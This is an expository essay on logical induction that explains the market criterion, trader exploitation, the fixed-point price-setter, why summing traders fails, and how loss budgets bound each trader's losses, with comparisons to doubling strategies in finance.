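# Why traders in a logical induction market need loss budgets

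## What is being traded, and what counts as exploiting the market?

Logical induction is a method for putting probabilities on mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced it. The method treats probabilities as prices in a market and requires that no trader from a very large class be able to make unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm that finds such prices combines infinitely many traders into one, which works only if each trader has a budget, meaning a cap on what it can lose.

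### Why put a probability on a theorem?

Even if you know exactly what program a computer is running, you could be unsure of its output because you haven't seen the input, which may have come from a coin toss. You could also know the input but not have worked out the output, for example if the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Thinking harder helps only with the second kind of uncertainty, which it can settle completely.

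Ordinary probability theory works for a coin toss but breaks down for a digit of π. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1+1=2" implies φ, since any statement implies a truth of arithmetic. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So if φ is true, a perfectly coherent reasoner has to be as sure of φ as of 1+1=2, even without having looked at any digits. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

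The usual argument for obeying those laws adds to the problem. It relies on the "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that a bookie who knows one logical fact you don't can run a Dutch book against you. Only someone who knew every logical fact would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea of a bookie but weaken the requirement. Their reasoner has to withstand only betting strategies that a computer can generate quickly, and it may lose money to them as long as the losses don't grow without limit.

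The need to assign probabilities to unproved statements also arises outside number theory. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, raises it for programs that choose how to act by searching for proofs. Such a program either finds a proof within its allotted effort or doesn't, and it cannot represent a statement as probably true.

### Shares, worlds and trades

A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and $0 if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence and must buy or sell any number of shares at that price. A price of 75 cents on day n means the reasoner assigns the sentence a probability of 75% that day. The market is the sequence of these daily price lists, and a computer program must be able to produce it.

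True sentences are revealed gradually by a deductive process, a computable procedure that releases a growing finite set of proven sentences, day by day. One can picture mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a database. In the standard example, by day n the process has released every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

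Before a sentence is settled, its shares have no definite value, so we value them in imagined worlds. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if every sentence the deductive process has released by then is true in it, and if it treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly, so that a sentence and its negation are never both true. The sentence "1+1=2" contains no "and", "or" or "not", so until the process releases it (or something that settles it), a world where it is false can still be plausible. The test is deliberately weak because a computer can check a finite piece of a world against a finite list of proven sentences, but no program can decide in general whether a world fits everything that will ever follow from the axioms.

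Now for the trades. A trading strategy for day n gives, for each of finitely many sentences, the number of shares to buy or sell, as a function of the prices up to and including that day. It also records the cash. Say that φ costs 40 cents, ψ costs 30 cents, and the strategy buys 3 shares of φ and sells 2 of ψ. That costs $1.20 and brings in 60 cents, so the full record of the trade is

−0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ.

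At the day's prices for φ and ψ, the trade is worth −0.60 + 1.20 − 0.60 = 0. Every trade is worth zero at the prices at which it is made, because its cash term is defined as minus the cost of the shares. It gains or loses only to the extent that the truth differs from those prices.

Because the amounts depend on prices, a strategy can respond to price changes. One example from Garrabrant and colleagues compares the price of φ with the price of its double negation, "not not φ". If φ is cheaper by δ, the strategy buys δ shares of φ and sells δ shares of the double negation. If φ is more expensive, it does the reverse. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so their payouts cancel and the strategy gains δ shares times the price gap of δ. With a gap of 10 cents, it trades a tenth of a share of each sentence and is sure to gain one cent.

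A trader is a sequence of such strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program can write down the strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n⁵. The time allowed can therefore increase from day to day, but not exponentially. Other limits are possible, and a stricter one would give a market that is easier to run but misses more patterns.

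Finally, a trader's plausible net worth on day n is the value of all its cash and shares so far, as judged by some world that is plausible on that day. There are usually many such worlds, and so many assessments. Take a trader that has bought 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents. It has spent $5 and holds

−5 + 10φ + 10ψ.

This trader's net worth is −$5 in a world where both sentences are false, and −5 + 10 = +$5 in a world where φ is true and ψ is false. If the deductive process then releases "φ or ψ", worlds where both are false stop being plausible. The trader's net worth is at least +$5 in every remaining world, even if the process never proves φ or ψ individually.

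### Exploitation

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share of it each day. After n days the trader has spent n/2 dollars and holds n shares. Suppose also that the deductive process releases "1+1=2" on day 10. On day 9 the trader is down $4.50 in the plausible worlds where the sentence is false. On day 10 those worlds are no longer plausible, so the trader is up $5 in every plausible world, and it gains another 50 cents each day after that. Its plausible losses never exceed $4.50, and its winnings grow without bound.

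A trader exploits the market if the set of its plausible net worths, over every day and every world plausible on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

To exploit the market, a trader must have bounded possible losses and unbounded possible winnings. A trader that makes a million dollars and then stops does not exploit the market, because its winnings are bounded, so a reasoner may lose that million and still count as rational in this sense. A trader whose possible losses are unbounded doesn't exploit the market either, however much it might win.

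The upper half is easier to satisfy than it looks, because the trader's worth has to keep growing without limit only in *some* plausible worlds. Suppose that a sentence is never refuted and yet its price halves each day, from 50 cents to 25 to 12.5 and so on. A trader who buys one share a day spends less than $1 in total. After n days, the trader's worth is more than n − 1 dollars in a plausible world where the sentence is true. This counts as exploitation, even if no proof ever turns up and no share ever pays. If no trader can exploit the market, then the price of a sentence that the axioms leave open cannot sink to zero. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists this property among the consequences of its definition.

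A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Such a market is called a logical inductor. The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

Many properties follow from the requirement that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market, all for much the same reason. If prices kept missing a pattern that a fast program could spot, a trader using that program could keep profiting from it. For example, suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every n, but no general proof of this exists and the program takes longer and longer to run for larger n. A logical inductor's price on day n for the sentence "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n grows, possibly long before anyone could run the program to check. These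 guarantees hold only in the long run. No computable function can bound how long the prices of theorems take to get close to $1, and *Logical Induction* describes its algorithm as impractical.

### Setting prices against one trader

The existence proof starts from a smaller problem, which is to find prices at which one given trader cannot make money. A subroutine called the price-setter (MarketMaker in the paper) solves it. Each day the price-setter receives the trader's strategy, meaning the whole function from prices to trades, and uses it to choose that day's prices.

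The trades depend on the prices, and the prices are supposed to depend on the trades. This circularity can be a problem. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. (Arithmetic can express such sentences.) If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and buyers profit; otherwise, χ is false and sellers profit. Suppose a strategy buys a share of χ whenever the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. This strategy trades at every price, because it switches directly from buying to selling.

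So the theory requires the amounts in a strategy to be continuous functions of the prices, which means that a small enough change in price changes the trade only slightly. A strategy that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues also want strategies to be easy to write down, so they build the amounts from past and present prices and rational numbers, using addition, multiplication, the maximum of two quantities, and a form of division that never divides by zero.

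This rule restricts traders only slightly. A continuous trader can't follow the instruction "buy below 3 cents, sell above 3 cents" exactly, but it can approximate it arbitrarily closely by tapering its orders near 3 cents. *Market Logic I*, a later sketch of a similar market, instead lets a strategy return a whole range of trades at the critical price, and relies on Kakutani's more general fixed-point theorem rather than continuity.

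With many sentences in play, finding a middle price for each takes more care, since the order for one sentence may depend on the price of another. The proof uses an adjustment rule. Start from any list of prices, look at what the trader would do at those prices, and change each price as follows:

new price of φ = old price of φ + number of φ shares bought, cut off at 0 and 1.

Shares sold count as negative. Adding shares to dollars is odd, as the authors concede, but the rule pushes prices up where the trader buys and down where it sells. The rule is also continuous, because the strategy is. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from a solid cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was. The possible price lists for k sentences form a k-dimensional cube, so the rule leaves at least one price list unchanged.

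At prices the rule leaves unchanged, the trader buys φ only if its price is already $1, because buying makes the rule raise any lower price. Likewise, it sells φ only if the price is already $0. A share is never worth more than $1 or less than $0, so the day's trade gains nothing in any world, plausible or not. The trader who bought "1+1=2" every day regardless of price would pay $1 a share.

A computer cannot always compute this fixed point exactly, because the exact prices may not be rational numbers, so the price-setter looks for prices close to it. The strategy for day n mentions a finite number k of sentences, so only 2ᵏ combinations of true and false affect its outcome. The trader's gain in the best of these cases varies continuously with the prices and is at most zero at the fixed point, so some list of rational prices near that point keeps the gain below 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The price-setter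 tries the lists of rational prices one by one, computes the trade and its value in each of the 2ᵏ cases, and stops at the first list where the gain is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every case. The search always ends because Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the fixed point exists, though the theorem doesn't give its location.

The trader can thus gain at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, 12.5 cents on day 3, and so on. These gains total less than $1 however long trading continues, so the trader's net worth is under $1 in every world on every day, and the trader does not exploit the market. The bound doesn't depend on the deductive process, which the price-setter never uses.

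This method handles only one trader. If the price-setter is working against a trader that deals only in Goldbach's conjecture, it sets a price of 0 for every sentence that trader's strategy leaves out, including "1+1=2". A second trader could then get a free share of "1+1=2" every day, and each share would be worth $1 once the deductive process released that sentence. The criterion requires a single market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. There are infinitely many of these traders, but the price-setter can take only one strategy a day. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore put each trader on a budget, merge them all into a single combined trader, and set prices against that one. The budgets are needed because one trader's losses could otherwise exceed any amount another trader wins.

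## How can a trader come to owe an unlimited amount?

The definition of a trader includes no starting capital or credit limit. The cash term records what each day's trade costs, but nobody compares that cost with a balance. A trader can start with nothing and buy $100 of shares every day forever. It can also sell shares it doesn't own. Selling a share of φ at 30 cents brings in 30 cents now and leaves the trader owing $1 if φ is true.

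An efficiently computable trader can still place enormous orders, because the requirement limits only the time spent writing the strategy down, and large numbers are quick to write. An order for 10ⁿ shares on day n takes only n + 1 digits. The notation that Garrabrant and colleagues use for strategies is even more compact, because a strategy may define a quantity on one line and reuse it on the next. A strategy that starts with 10 and squares it ten times, using one line for each squaring, can order 10¹⁰²⁴ shares.

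### The worst plausible world does the accounting

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example order that helps compare a trader's possible loss with the cash it spends. The trader can do some arithmetic and treats Goldbach's conjecture as overpriced. It buys 4 shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells 3 shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sells 1 share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, for a net outlay of $2.47.

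The trader has spent a net $2.47, but it could lose much more. Until the deductive process releases something that bears on these sentences, there is a plausible world where "1+1=2" is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true. In that world the trader's 4 shares of "1+1=2" are worthless and it owes $3 on one sale and $1 on the other, so its net worth is −$6.47. Once the process releases "1+1=2", the worst remaining world is one where Goldbach's conjecture is true, and there the trader is up 53 cents (−2.47 + 4 − 1). The trader was right about 1+1 from the start, but its worst-case net worth didn't improve until the process released "1+1=2".

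A trader can make only good purchases and still have its net worth fall without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that spends $1 every day on shares it will be able to sell for $2, but it must wait until day 4n to sell what it bought on day n. By day 400 the trader has spent $400 and has sold only the purchases of the first 100 days, for $200. If all the unsold shares are worthless in some plausible world, its net worth there is −$200. By day 4,000 it is −$2,000, and on day n it is about −n/2. Because its net worth has no lower bound, this trader doesn't exploit the market.

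### Ten shares, then a hundred, then a thousand

Even a trader that gets its money back the next day can come to owe an unlimited amount if it keeps raising its stakes. Garrabrant and colleagues sketch a trader that buys 10 shares of a sentence φ and sells them at a profit, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. They don't specify prices, so suppose φ costs 40 cents on odd days and 60 cents on even days, and stays unsettled throughout. The trader buys on odd days and sells on even days.

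| Day | Trade | Cash afterwards | Net worth if φ is false | Net worth if φ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | buys 10 | −$4 | −$4 | +$6 |
| 2 | sells 10 | +$2 | +$2 | +$2 |
| 3 | buys 100 | −$38 | −$38 | +$62 |
| 4 | sells 100 | +$22 | +$22 | +$22 |
| 5 | buys 1,000 | −$378 | −$378 | +$622 |
| 6 | sells 1,000 | +$222 | +$222 | +$222 |

The trader makes money on every batch, but its earlier profits cover only 5 or 6 percent of the cost of the next one, so each purchase puts it deeper in debt than the last. Its worst net worth falls from −$4 to −$38 to −$378, and then to −$3,778 on day 7. Its plausible net worth has no upper bound, but it has no lower bound either, so the trader doesn't exploit the market.

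These figures measure what the trader had at risk, even though it never lost money. If the process had refuted φ on day 6, before the trader could sell, the trader would have held 1,000 worthless shares and owed $378.

The trader can avoid unlimited debt by buying 10 shares on every odd day and selling them on every even day, without ever increasing the batch. Its worst possible net worth is −$4 on day 1, −$2 on day 3 and $0 on day 5, and rises by $2 with each later purchase. Because its net worth never falls below −$4 and its profits have no limit, it exploits the market. Its profits grow far more slowly than the escalating trader's, but exploitation doesn't require fast growth.

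### How traders in the proofs limit their own losses

To prove that logical inductors have some good property, Garrabrant and colleagues construct an efficiently computable trader that would exploit any market lacking that property. They have to build a limit on losses into each trader by hand.

Their proof that prices converge starts from a price that swings forever. Say that it falls below 40 cents infinitely often and rises above 60 cents infinitely often, this time on no fixed schedule. Since its orders must be continuous in the prices, the trader tapers them. Its buying strength is 0 at 45 cents and above, rises in a straight line as the price drops, and is 1 at 40 cents and below. Its selling strength is 0 up to 55 cents and reaches 1 at 60 cents. Each day it trades as follows:

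- amount bought = (1 − shares held) × buying strength
- amount sold = shares held × selling strength

Suppose the trader holds no shares and the price is 42 cents. The buying strength is 0.6, so it buys 0.6 of a share. If the price is 40 cents the next day, it buys the other 0.4. Its holdings always stay between zero and one share.

This puts a floor under its cash. If every trade had taken place at exactly 50 cents, the trader would be down 50 cents for each share it now holds, so 50 cents at most. In fact it buys at 45 cents or less and sells at 55 cents or more, which is at least 5 cents better on every share traded. So

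cash ≥ −0.50 + 0.05 × (number of shares bought and sold so far).

The trader's shares can't be worth less than zero, so its net worth never falls below −50 cents in any world. Because the price keeps swinging, the trader goes from no shares to one share and back infinitely many times. The number of shares it trades and its net worth in every world both grow without limit.

The formula uses the number of shares held, which depends on all earlier prices, so the trader writes out the formulas for all its past trades inside each new strategy. That takes about three lines per day, or about 3n lines on day n, which the trader can write in polynomial time.

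Other proofs cap different quantities, such as total spending. The trader who bought one share a day at halving prices spent less than $1 in total only because the price halved every day. To cover prices that fall to zero slowly or unevenly, Garrabrant and colleagues have the trader buy its first share only once the price is at most 1/2, its second only once the price is at most 1/4, and so on, which again keeps total spending under $1.

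Trading on a sequence of different sentences takes more care, because the trader can have money tied up in many of them at once. Suppose the market keeps charging 5 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7", and that about one in ten of these sentences is true, whichever of them a fast program picks out. Buying them is profitable on average, but later digits take longer to settle, so the trader could accumulate unsettled shares. It therefore never holds more than one unsettled share in total, counting fractions. To find out what has settled, it must run the deductive process, which may be slow. On day n it spends at most n steps on each check, so it may not learn that a share has settled until long afterward. Until then it counts the share as unsettled, so the delay slows its trading but adds no risk.

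### The return-on-investment lemma

Several proofs need this kind of bookkeeping for whole trading plans that run over many days, so Garrabrant and colleagues put it into a lemma. Suppose a manager has an endless line of employees, each a trader with its own plan, and employee k does nothing before day k. The size of an employee's plan is the total number of shares it will ever buy or sell. Each share traded can lose at most $1, so a plan of size 0.5 can lose at most 50 cents.

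Suppose every plan eventually gains at least a fixed fraction ε of its size in every world consistent with the axioms. By the lemma, if the market is a logical inductor, the sizes of the plans must shrink towards zero. Otherwise the manager could exploit the market by copying the employees.

Copying them all in full would be the mistake of the trader that waits until day 4n for its money. So the manager copies each new employee at a reduced scale:

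scale for employee k = 1 − (total size, as copied, of all earlier plans still open).

Suppose every plan has size 0.5. The manager copies employee 1 in full, which puts 0.5 at risk. It copies employee 2 at scale 0.5, which adds 0.25, and employee 3 at scale 0.25, which adds 0.125, for a total of 0.875. If plan 1 then closes with a profit, the total falls to 0.375, and the manager copies employee 4 at scale 0.625. The total never exceeds 1, so the manager can never lose more than $1 on open plans.

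In the proof, the manager can treat a plan as closed once two conditions hold. The employee must have done all but a fraction ε/3 of its lifetime trading, and its holdings must be worth at least 2ε/3 of the plan's size in every world plausible that day. For a plan of size 1 with ε = 0.3, that means the employee has traded at least 0.9 of a share and its holdings are worth at least 20 cents in the worst case. The remaining trades can lose at most 10 cents, so a profit of at least 10 cents is guaranteed. As with the digits of π, the manager may not be able to confirm this until extremely late. But it eventually does so for every plan, so the money always becomes available again, and the guaranteed profits add up without limit if the plan sizes don't shrink to zero.

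The trader whose dollar doubles after a long wait can follow the same discipline. It invests $1 on day 1 and gets $2 on day 4. It invests $1 again that day and gets $2 on day 16, then repeats this on days 64, 256 and so on. It is never down by more than $1, and by day 4ᵐ it has made m dollars. On day 400 it has made $4, whereas the version that bought every day had a worst-case net worth of −$200. Making $10 takes about a million days, but the profit has no upper limit.

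The lemma's one demanding condition is that the manager must be able to work out the size of a plan when the employee starts, or it can't reserve the money. So to show that the market cannot keep underpricing old sentences at later dates, Garrabrant and colleagues assign one employee to each day. It buys whatever is underpriced that day, sells it later, and never buys anything else. An employee assigned to watch one sentence forever might have to buy it again and again, and nobody could say in advance how much it would trade.

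### Why exploitation needs a floor

Traders need loss budgets because exploitation requires limited possible losses as well as unlimited possible winnings. If it required only unlimited possible winnings, no market could satisfy the logical induction criterion, as a short derivation from the definitions shows.

The definition of a deductive process allows it to never release anything about an infinite list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, so that every assignment of true and false to them stays plausible forever. The existence theorem for logical inductors covers every deductive process, including this one. On day n, when φₙ has price pₙ, Trader A buys one share of φₙ and Trader B sells one. Any program that can list the sentences quickly can run either strategy.

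A does best in the world where all the sentences are true, and B does best in the world where all are false. After n days,

A's best net worth = (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)

B's best net worth = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

The two traders' possible winnings add up to exactly n, whatever prices the market sets. Since n grows without limit, at least one trader's possible winnings must too.

Because exploitation requires a floor on a trader's losses, the market can avoid being exploited by either A or B. A's worst net worth is −(p₁ + … + pₙ), which is B's best net worth with the sign reversed, and B's worst is the reverse of A's best. At a constant price of 50 cents, each trader could be up $50 or down $50 after 100 days. Their possible gains and losses both grow without limit, so neither exploits the market. Some prices still allow exploitation. If pₙ is 2⁻ⁿ, A exploits the market, just as a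 trader can exploit halving prices on a single sentence. For both traders to fail, the prices must add up to infinity and so must their distances from $1.

The argument also works if every sentence is eventually settled. Suppose the process settles φᵢ on day 2ⁱ, and that the sentences not yet settled can still be true or false in any combination. On a settled sentence, A gains exactly what B loses. By day 1,000 the process has settled nine sentences and 991 are still open, so the best possible net worths of A and B add up to $991. This sum still grows without limit, so one of the traders must again have unlimited possible winnings.

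### Doubling strategies in finance

A similar problem arises in mathematical finance. A gambler bets $1 on a fair coin, doubles the stake after every loss, and stops at the first win. With probability 1, the gambler eventually wins and ends up $1 ahead. But after ten losses in a row, the gambler is down $1,023 and needs to stake another $1,024. According to *Convex duality and Orlicz spaces in expected utility maximization* (2017), the economists Michael Harrison and David Kreps pointed out in 1979 that such doubling strategies give a sure profit in essentially any continuous-time model of asset prices if traders face no restrictions. *Negative Call Prices* (2012) notes that the same happens in discrete time if trading can go on forever, as it does in logical induction.

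The usual solution is to allow only strategies whose wealth never falls below some constant. The constant can be any amount, just as a trader's floor in logical induction can be −$4 or −$4 million. A gambler who can lose at most $1,023 has to stop after ten losses. The gambler then has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of winning $1 and a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing $1,023, for an average gain of zero. Dybvig and Huang showed in *Nonnegative Wealth, Absence of Arbitrage, and Feasible Consumption Plans* that forbidding negative wealth rules out every sure profit, if the model has probabilities that make all simple strategies fair bets.

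In finance, Biagini and Černý (2009) argue in *Admissible Strategies in Semimartingale Portfolio Selection* that a constant floor may exclude an investor's best strategy, and they propose a different rule for which strategies to admit. Finance also has a condition called "no unbounded profit with bounded risk", which Monoyios assumes in *Duality for optimal consumption under no unbounded profit with bounded risk*. The name would also suit the logical induction criterion, although finance starts from given probabilities for how prices will move, whereas in logical induction the prices themselves are supposed to become the probabilities.

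In finance, a trader must respect the floor on losses to trade at all, so the doubling gambler never enters the market. Logical induction instead makes the floor part of the definition of exploitation and lets every efficiently computable trader trade. The escalating trader is one of these, so an algorithm that combines all of them has to take its orders too.

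## Why does simply adding up the traders fail?

The price-setter can set prices against only one trader, so all the efficiently computable traders have to be combined into one. *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher, 2017) states that if the combined trader never exploits the market, then neither should any trader that went into it. A plain sum can't guarantee this, because one trader's losses can cancel another's winnings in the total.

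### Listing and weighting the traders

The plan needs a list of all efficiently computable traders. No program can decide in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues instead list every pair of a program and a polynomial f. On day n, the trader for that pair runs the program for at most f(n) steps. If the program produces a valid strategy in that time, the trader uses it; otherwise it doesn't trade that day. The time limit makes every trader on the list efficiently computable. Every efficiently computable trader is on the list, because some polynomial gives its program enough time. Repeats do no harm, and the list can be in any order.

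Trader k then gets the weight 2⁻ᵏ, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. If trader 2 orders 8 shares, the sum orders 2 shares for it. A trader that exploits the market still does so after we apply a fixed weight, because winnings that grow without limit still do so when divided by 4, and a floor of −$4 becomes a floor of −$1.

But weights alone don't make each day's total finite. If trader k orders 4ᵏ shares of the same sentence on day 1, its weighted order is 2ᵏ shares, and 2 + 4 + 8 + … has no finite total. The 2016 paper avoids this by keeping trader k out of the market until day k. In *Logical inductor construction*, a set of reading notes on the paper, IssaRice explains that the paper does this instead of relying on the weights so that there are only finitely many traders to deal with on any day. On day 5, the sum covers traders 1 to 5, each of which trades finitely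 many sentences, so a computer can write the sum down as an ordinary trading strategy.

Starting late doesn't stop a trader from exploiting the market. Trader 50 misses its first 49 days of trades, but each share traded can change its net worth by at most $1, so skipping those trades changes its net worth by at most a fixed amount. If the full version of trader 50 has limited losses and unlimited winnings, so does the version that starts on day 50.

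The price-setter can therefore set prices against the plain sum every day. The plan fails because traders in the sum can build up losses from one day to the next.

### One buyer and one seller

Suppose the deductive process releases "1+1=2" on day 1. Trader 1 buys one share of it every day, whatever the price, and trader 2 sells four. The rest of the list never trades. From day 2 on, when both are active, the weighted demand is

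1/2 × 1 − 1/4 × 4 = −1/2.

The sum therefore sells half a share at every price, and the price-setter's adjustment rule pushes the price down to 0. So the market prices a proven theorem at nothing, and each day looks like this:

| | Trade | Weight | Weighted trade | Gain at price 0 | Weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | buys 1 | 1/2 | +1/2 | +$1 | +$0.50 |
| Trader 2 | sells 4 | 1/4 | −1 | −$4 | −$1.00 |
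| Plain sum | | | −1/2 | | −$0.50 |

Trader 1 exploits the market because it gains $1 a day forever and never risks anything, but the sum of the traders loses 50 cents a day, so it does not exploit the market.

The price-setter only approximates the ideal price, but that changes little. In a world where "1+1=2" is false, the sum gains p/2 by selling half a share at price p. The price-setter limits this gain to at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n, so the price can be at most 50 cents on day 2, 25 cents on day 3, and half as much each day after that. Trader 1 therefore spends less than $1 in total from day 2 on. By day 100, trader 1 is up at least $98, trader 2 is down more than $390, and the sum is down about $49.

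The price-setter's guarantee holds throughout, since the combined trader gains almost nothing in the worlds where "1+1=2" is false and loses money in the others. But the guarantee doesn't limit losses. IssaRice notes, about the step that establishes it, that the trader could do arbitrarily badly.

Checking only plausible worlds, and so ignoring those where 1+1 isn't 2, wouldn't solve the problem. The price-setter would no longer reject a price of $1, which it does only because the sum would gain 50 cents a day in the ignored worlds. But in every plausible world the sum loses (1 − p)/2 dollars by selling half a share at price p, so it never gains and every price from $0 to $1 would pass the check. The price-setter could still choose $0 or 50 cents, and trader 1 would still exploit the market.

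### Other weights don't help

In this example, we could make the plan work by giving trader 2 a weight of 1/16. The demand would be 1/2 − 4/16 = +1/4, and the price would go to nearly $1, where neither trader wins or loses much. But we have to choose the weights before we know what the traders will do.

Let the weights be any two positive numbers, w₁ and w₂, and let trader 2 sell n shares on day n instead of four. The demand on day n is

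w₁ − w₂ × n,

which is negative once n is greater than w₁/w₂. With weights of 1/2 and 1/4, this happens on day 3. If we cut trader 2's weight to one millionth, it happens on day 500,001. Until then trader 1 pays close to $1 for shares worth $1, which costs it nothing. After that it gets them almost free, every day, forever. A smaller weight for trader 2 postpones the exploitation but can't prevent it.

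The seller does not need to place large orders either. If a trader who sells one share a day is first on the list, with weight 1/2, and the buyer is second, with weight 1/4, the demand is −1/4 and the price again goes to 0. The list can be in any order, so the trader who is right may have the smaller weight.

The sum can fail even when no single trader has unlimited losses, so excluding traders with unlimited losses would not be enough to fix it. Suppose trader 1 is still the buyer, and each later trader k trades only once, selling 2ᵏ shares of "1+1=2" on day k. Trader k can never lose more than 2ᵏ dollars. But its weight scales those 2ᵏ shares down to exactly one, so the demand on every day from day 2 on is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, as before. Trader 1 gains nearly $1 a day, and each day a new seller takes the loss.

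### The missing constant

To prove that a sum of traders is a fair stand-in for its members, we would like to argue as follows. Suppose trader k exploits the market. In any plausible world, on any day,

net worth of the sum = 2⁻ᵏ × (net worth of trader k) + (weighted net worth of all the others).

Suppose also that the last term never falls below some fixed amount −C, on any day or in any plausible world. Then

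net worth of the sum ≥ 2⁻ᵏ × (net worth of trader k) − C.

Suppose trader k exploits the market. Its net worth then has a floor but no upper bound, so the same is true of the sum's net worth. The sum therefore exploits the market too, which the price-setter makes impossible. So trader k can't exploit the market, and neither can any other trader on the list.

The only faulty step is the assumption that C exists. In the buyer-and-seller example, the others' weighted net worth falls by about $1 a day, so C would have to be at least about $10 by day 10 and $1,000 by day 1,000, and no fixed number is large enough for every day. Without C, the sum can lose its share of trader 1's winnings, and its losses can grow without limit.

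Only the other traders' losses are a problem here, since any gains would add to the sum. It would also be enough to bound the weighted total, even if some individual trader lost without limit, as long as the others' gains always made up for it. But the definition of a trader guarantees neither bound. In *Market Logic I*, by contrast, the market-maker rejects any trade that a trader can't afford, and the total amount of money is limited, so debts like trader 2's can't arise.

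Garrabrant and colleagues obtain such a constant, $2, by changing the traders before adding them up. Each changed trader's possible losses have a known limit, and the weights make those limits add up to a finite total.

### Which lists does this rule out?

So far the lists have contained only buyers and sellers of one sentence, but the theorem needs a list of every efficiently computable trader. That list would include infinitely many traders besides trader 1 and trader 2, and some of them might buy "1+1=2" and push its price back up. We can't tell from the small examples what would happen then.

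But we can also build a complete list of traders on which the plain sum fails, using an idea from *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, a post about which price sequences a market of traders can produce. For any trader T and any prices, we can imagine another trader who makes exactly the opposite trades at those prices. Their trades cancel, so the prices stay the same. The post points out that this works even if T is exploiting the market.

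Given any list of all the efficiently computable traders, we can insert after each trader T a new trader who makes the opposite of T's trades at twice the size. If T buys 3 shares, the new trader sells 6. The new trader is also efficiently computable, since it only has to multiply T's orders by −2, so the new list still contains all the efficiently computable traders and no others. Each new trader is one place below T in the list and has half of T's weight, so its doubled orders cancel T's exactly.

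On day 100, traders 1 to 100 are active and form 50 complete pairs, so their sum trades nothing at any price. The price-setter gives a price of 0 to every sentence the sum leaves out, so it prices every sentence at 0. The same happens on every even-numbered day. (On odd days the latest trader has no partner yet, so the sum can trade.) A trader who buys one share of "1+1=2" on each even day therefore pays nothing. By day 100 it holds 50 shares, worth $50 in every plausible world, and its holdings keep growing. It exploits the market, although it is on the list of traders the market was supposed to withstand. Its $50 gain doesn't show up in the sum because its opposite, also on the list, has lost $100 by then and counts at half the weight.

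So the plain sum doesn't guarantee a logical inductor, even when the list is complete. The argument above doesn't rule out the possibility that another order happens to balance the traders so that none of them exploits the resulting prices.

We can't save the proof by showing that each trader's losses are limited. Suppose the deductive process leaves an infinite list of sentences unsettled, and each day one of the two traders from earlier buys a new sentence from that list while the other sells it. At any prices, at least one of them has unlimited possible losses, and every complete list of traders includes both. For that deductive process, a proof that worked for a particular order of traders would have to show that other traders' gains always cover such losses.

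Limits on losses also solve the problem of cancelling pairs. As *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* explains, if T's gains are unlimited, a trader with limited money who does the opposite of T goes broke and can no longer cancel T's trades. If T's possible gains are limited, the opposite trader's possible losses are too, so it can go on cancelling T's trades forever. This does no harm because T isn't exploiting the market.

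## How does a loss budget change what a trader does, and what does it guarantee?

A budget is a whole number b of dollars, the most a trader may lose in any plausible world. The budgeting procedure, which Garrabrant and colleagues call Budgeter, produces a copy of a trader that stays within a given budget. The copy makes the same trades as the original until the day the original's net worth reaches −b or lower in some plausible world. On that day the copy makes the original's trade, scaled down if necessary, and then never trades again. The copy's net worth never falls below −b, a limit that the plain sum of traders lacked.

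### The rule for one day

The procedure computes the copy's strategy for day n from the budget b, the original's strategies for days 1 to n, the prices on days 1 to n − 1, and the sentences the deductive process has released so far. It does this in two steps.

1. If the original's net worth was −b or lower on any earlier day, in any world plausible on that day, the copy trades nothing on day n.
2. Otherwise, the copy makes the original's trade for day n, multiplied by this scale:

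scale = the smallest value of 1 / max(1, L(W) / M(W)), over all worlds W plausible on day n.

L(W) is the amount that the original trader's trade for day n would lose in world W, and it is negative if the trade would gain. M(W) is the money the original trader has left in W, which is b plus its net worth in W at the end of day n − 1. The expression max(1, x) is the larger of 1 and x.

If the trade gains money in W, or loses no more than the money left, then L(W)/M(W) is at most 1, so the maximum and the value for that world are both 1. If the trade would lose $30 and only $10 is left, the ratio is 3 and the value is 1/3. Multiplying the trade by 1/3 cuts the loss to $10.

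Different worlds may give different scales, and the procedure uses the smallest. In IssaRice's example, you have $10, Alice says a trade will lose $30, and Bob says it will lose $50. If one of them must be right but you don't know which, the safe scale is 10/50, based on Bob's figure. The scaled trade then loses $10 if Bob is right and $6 if Alice is.

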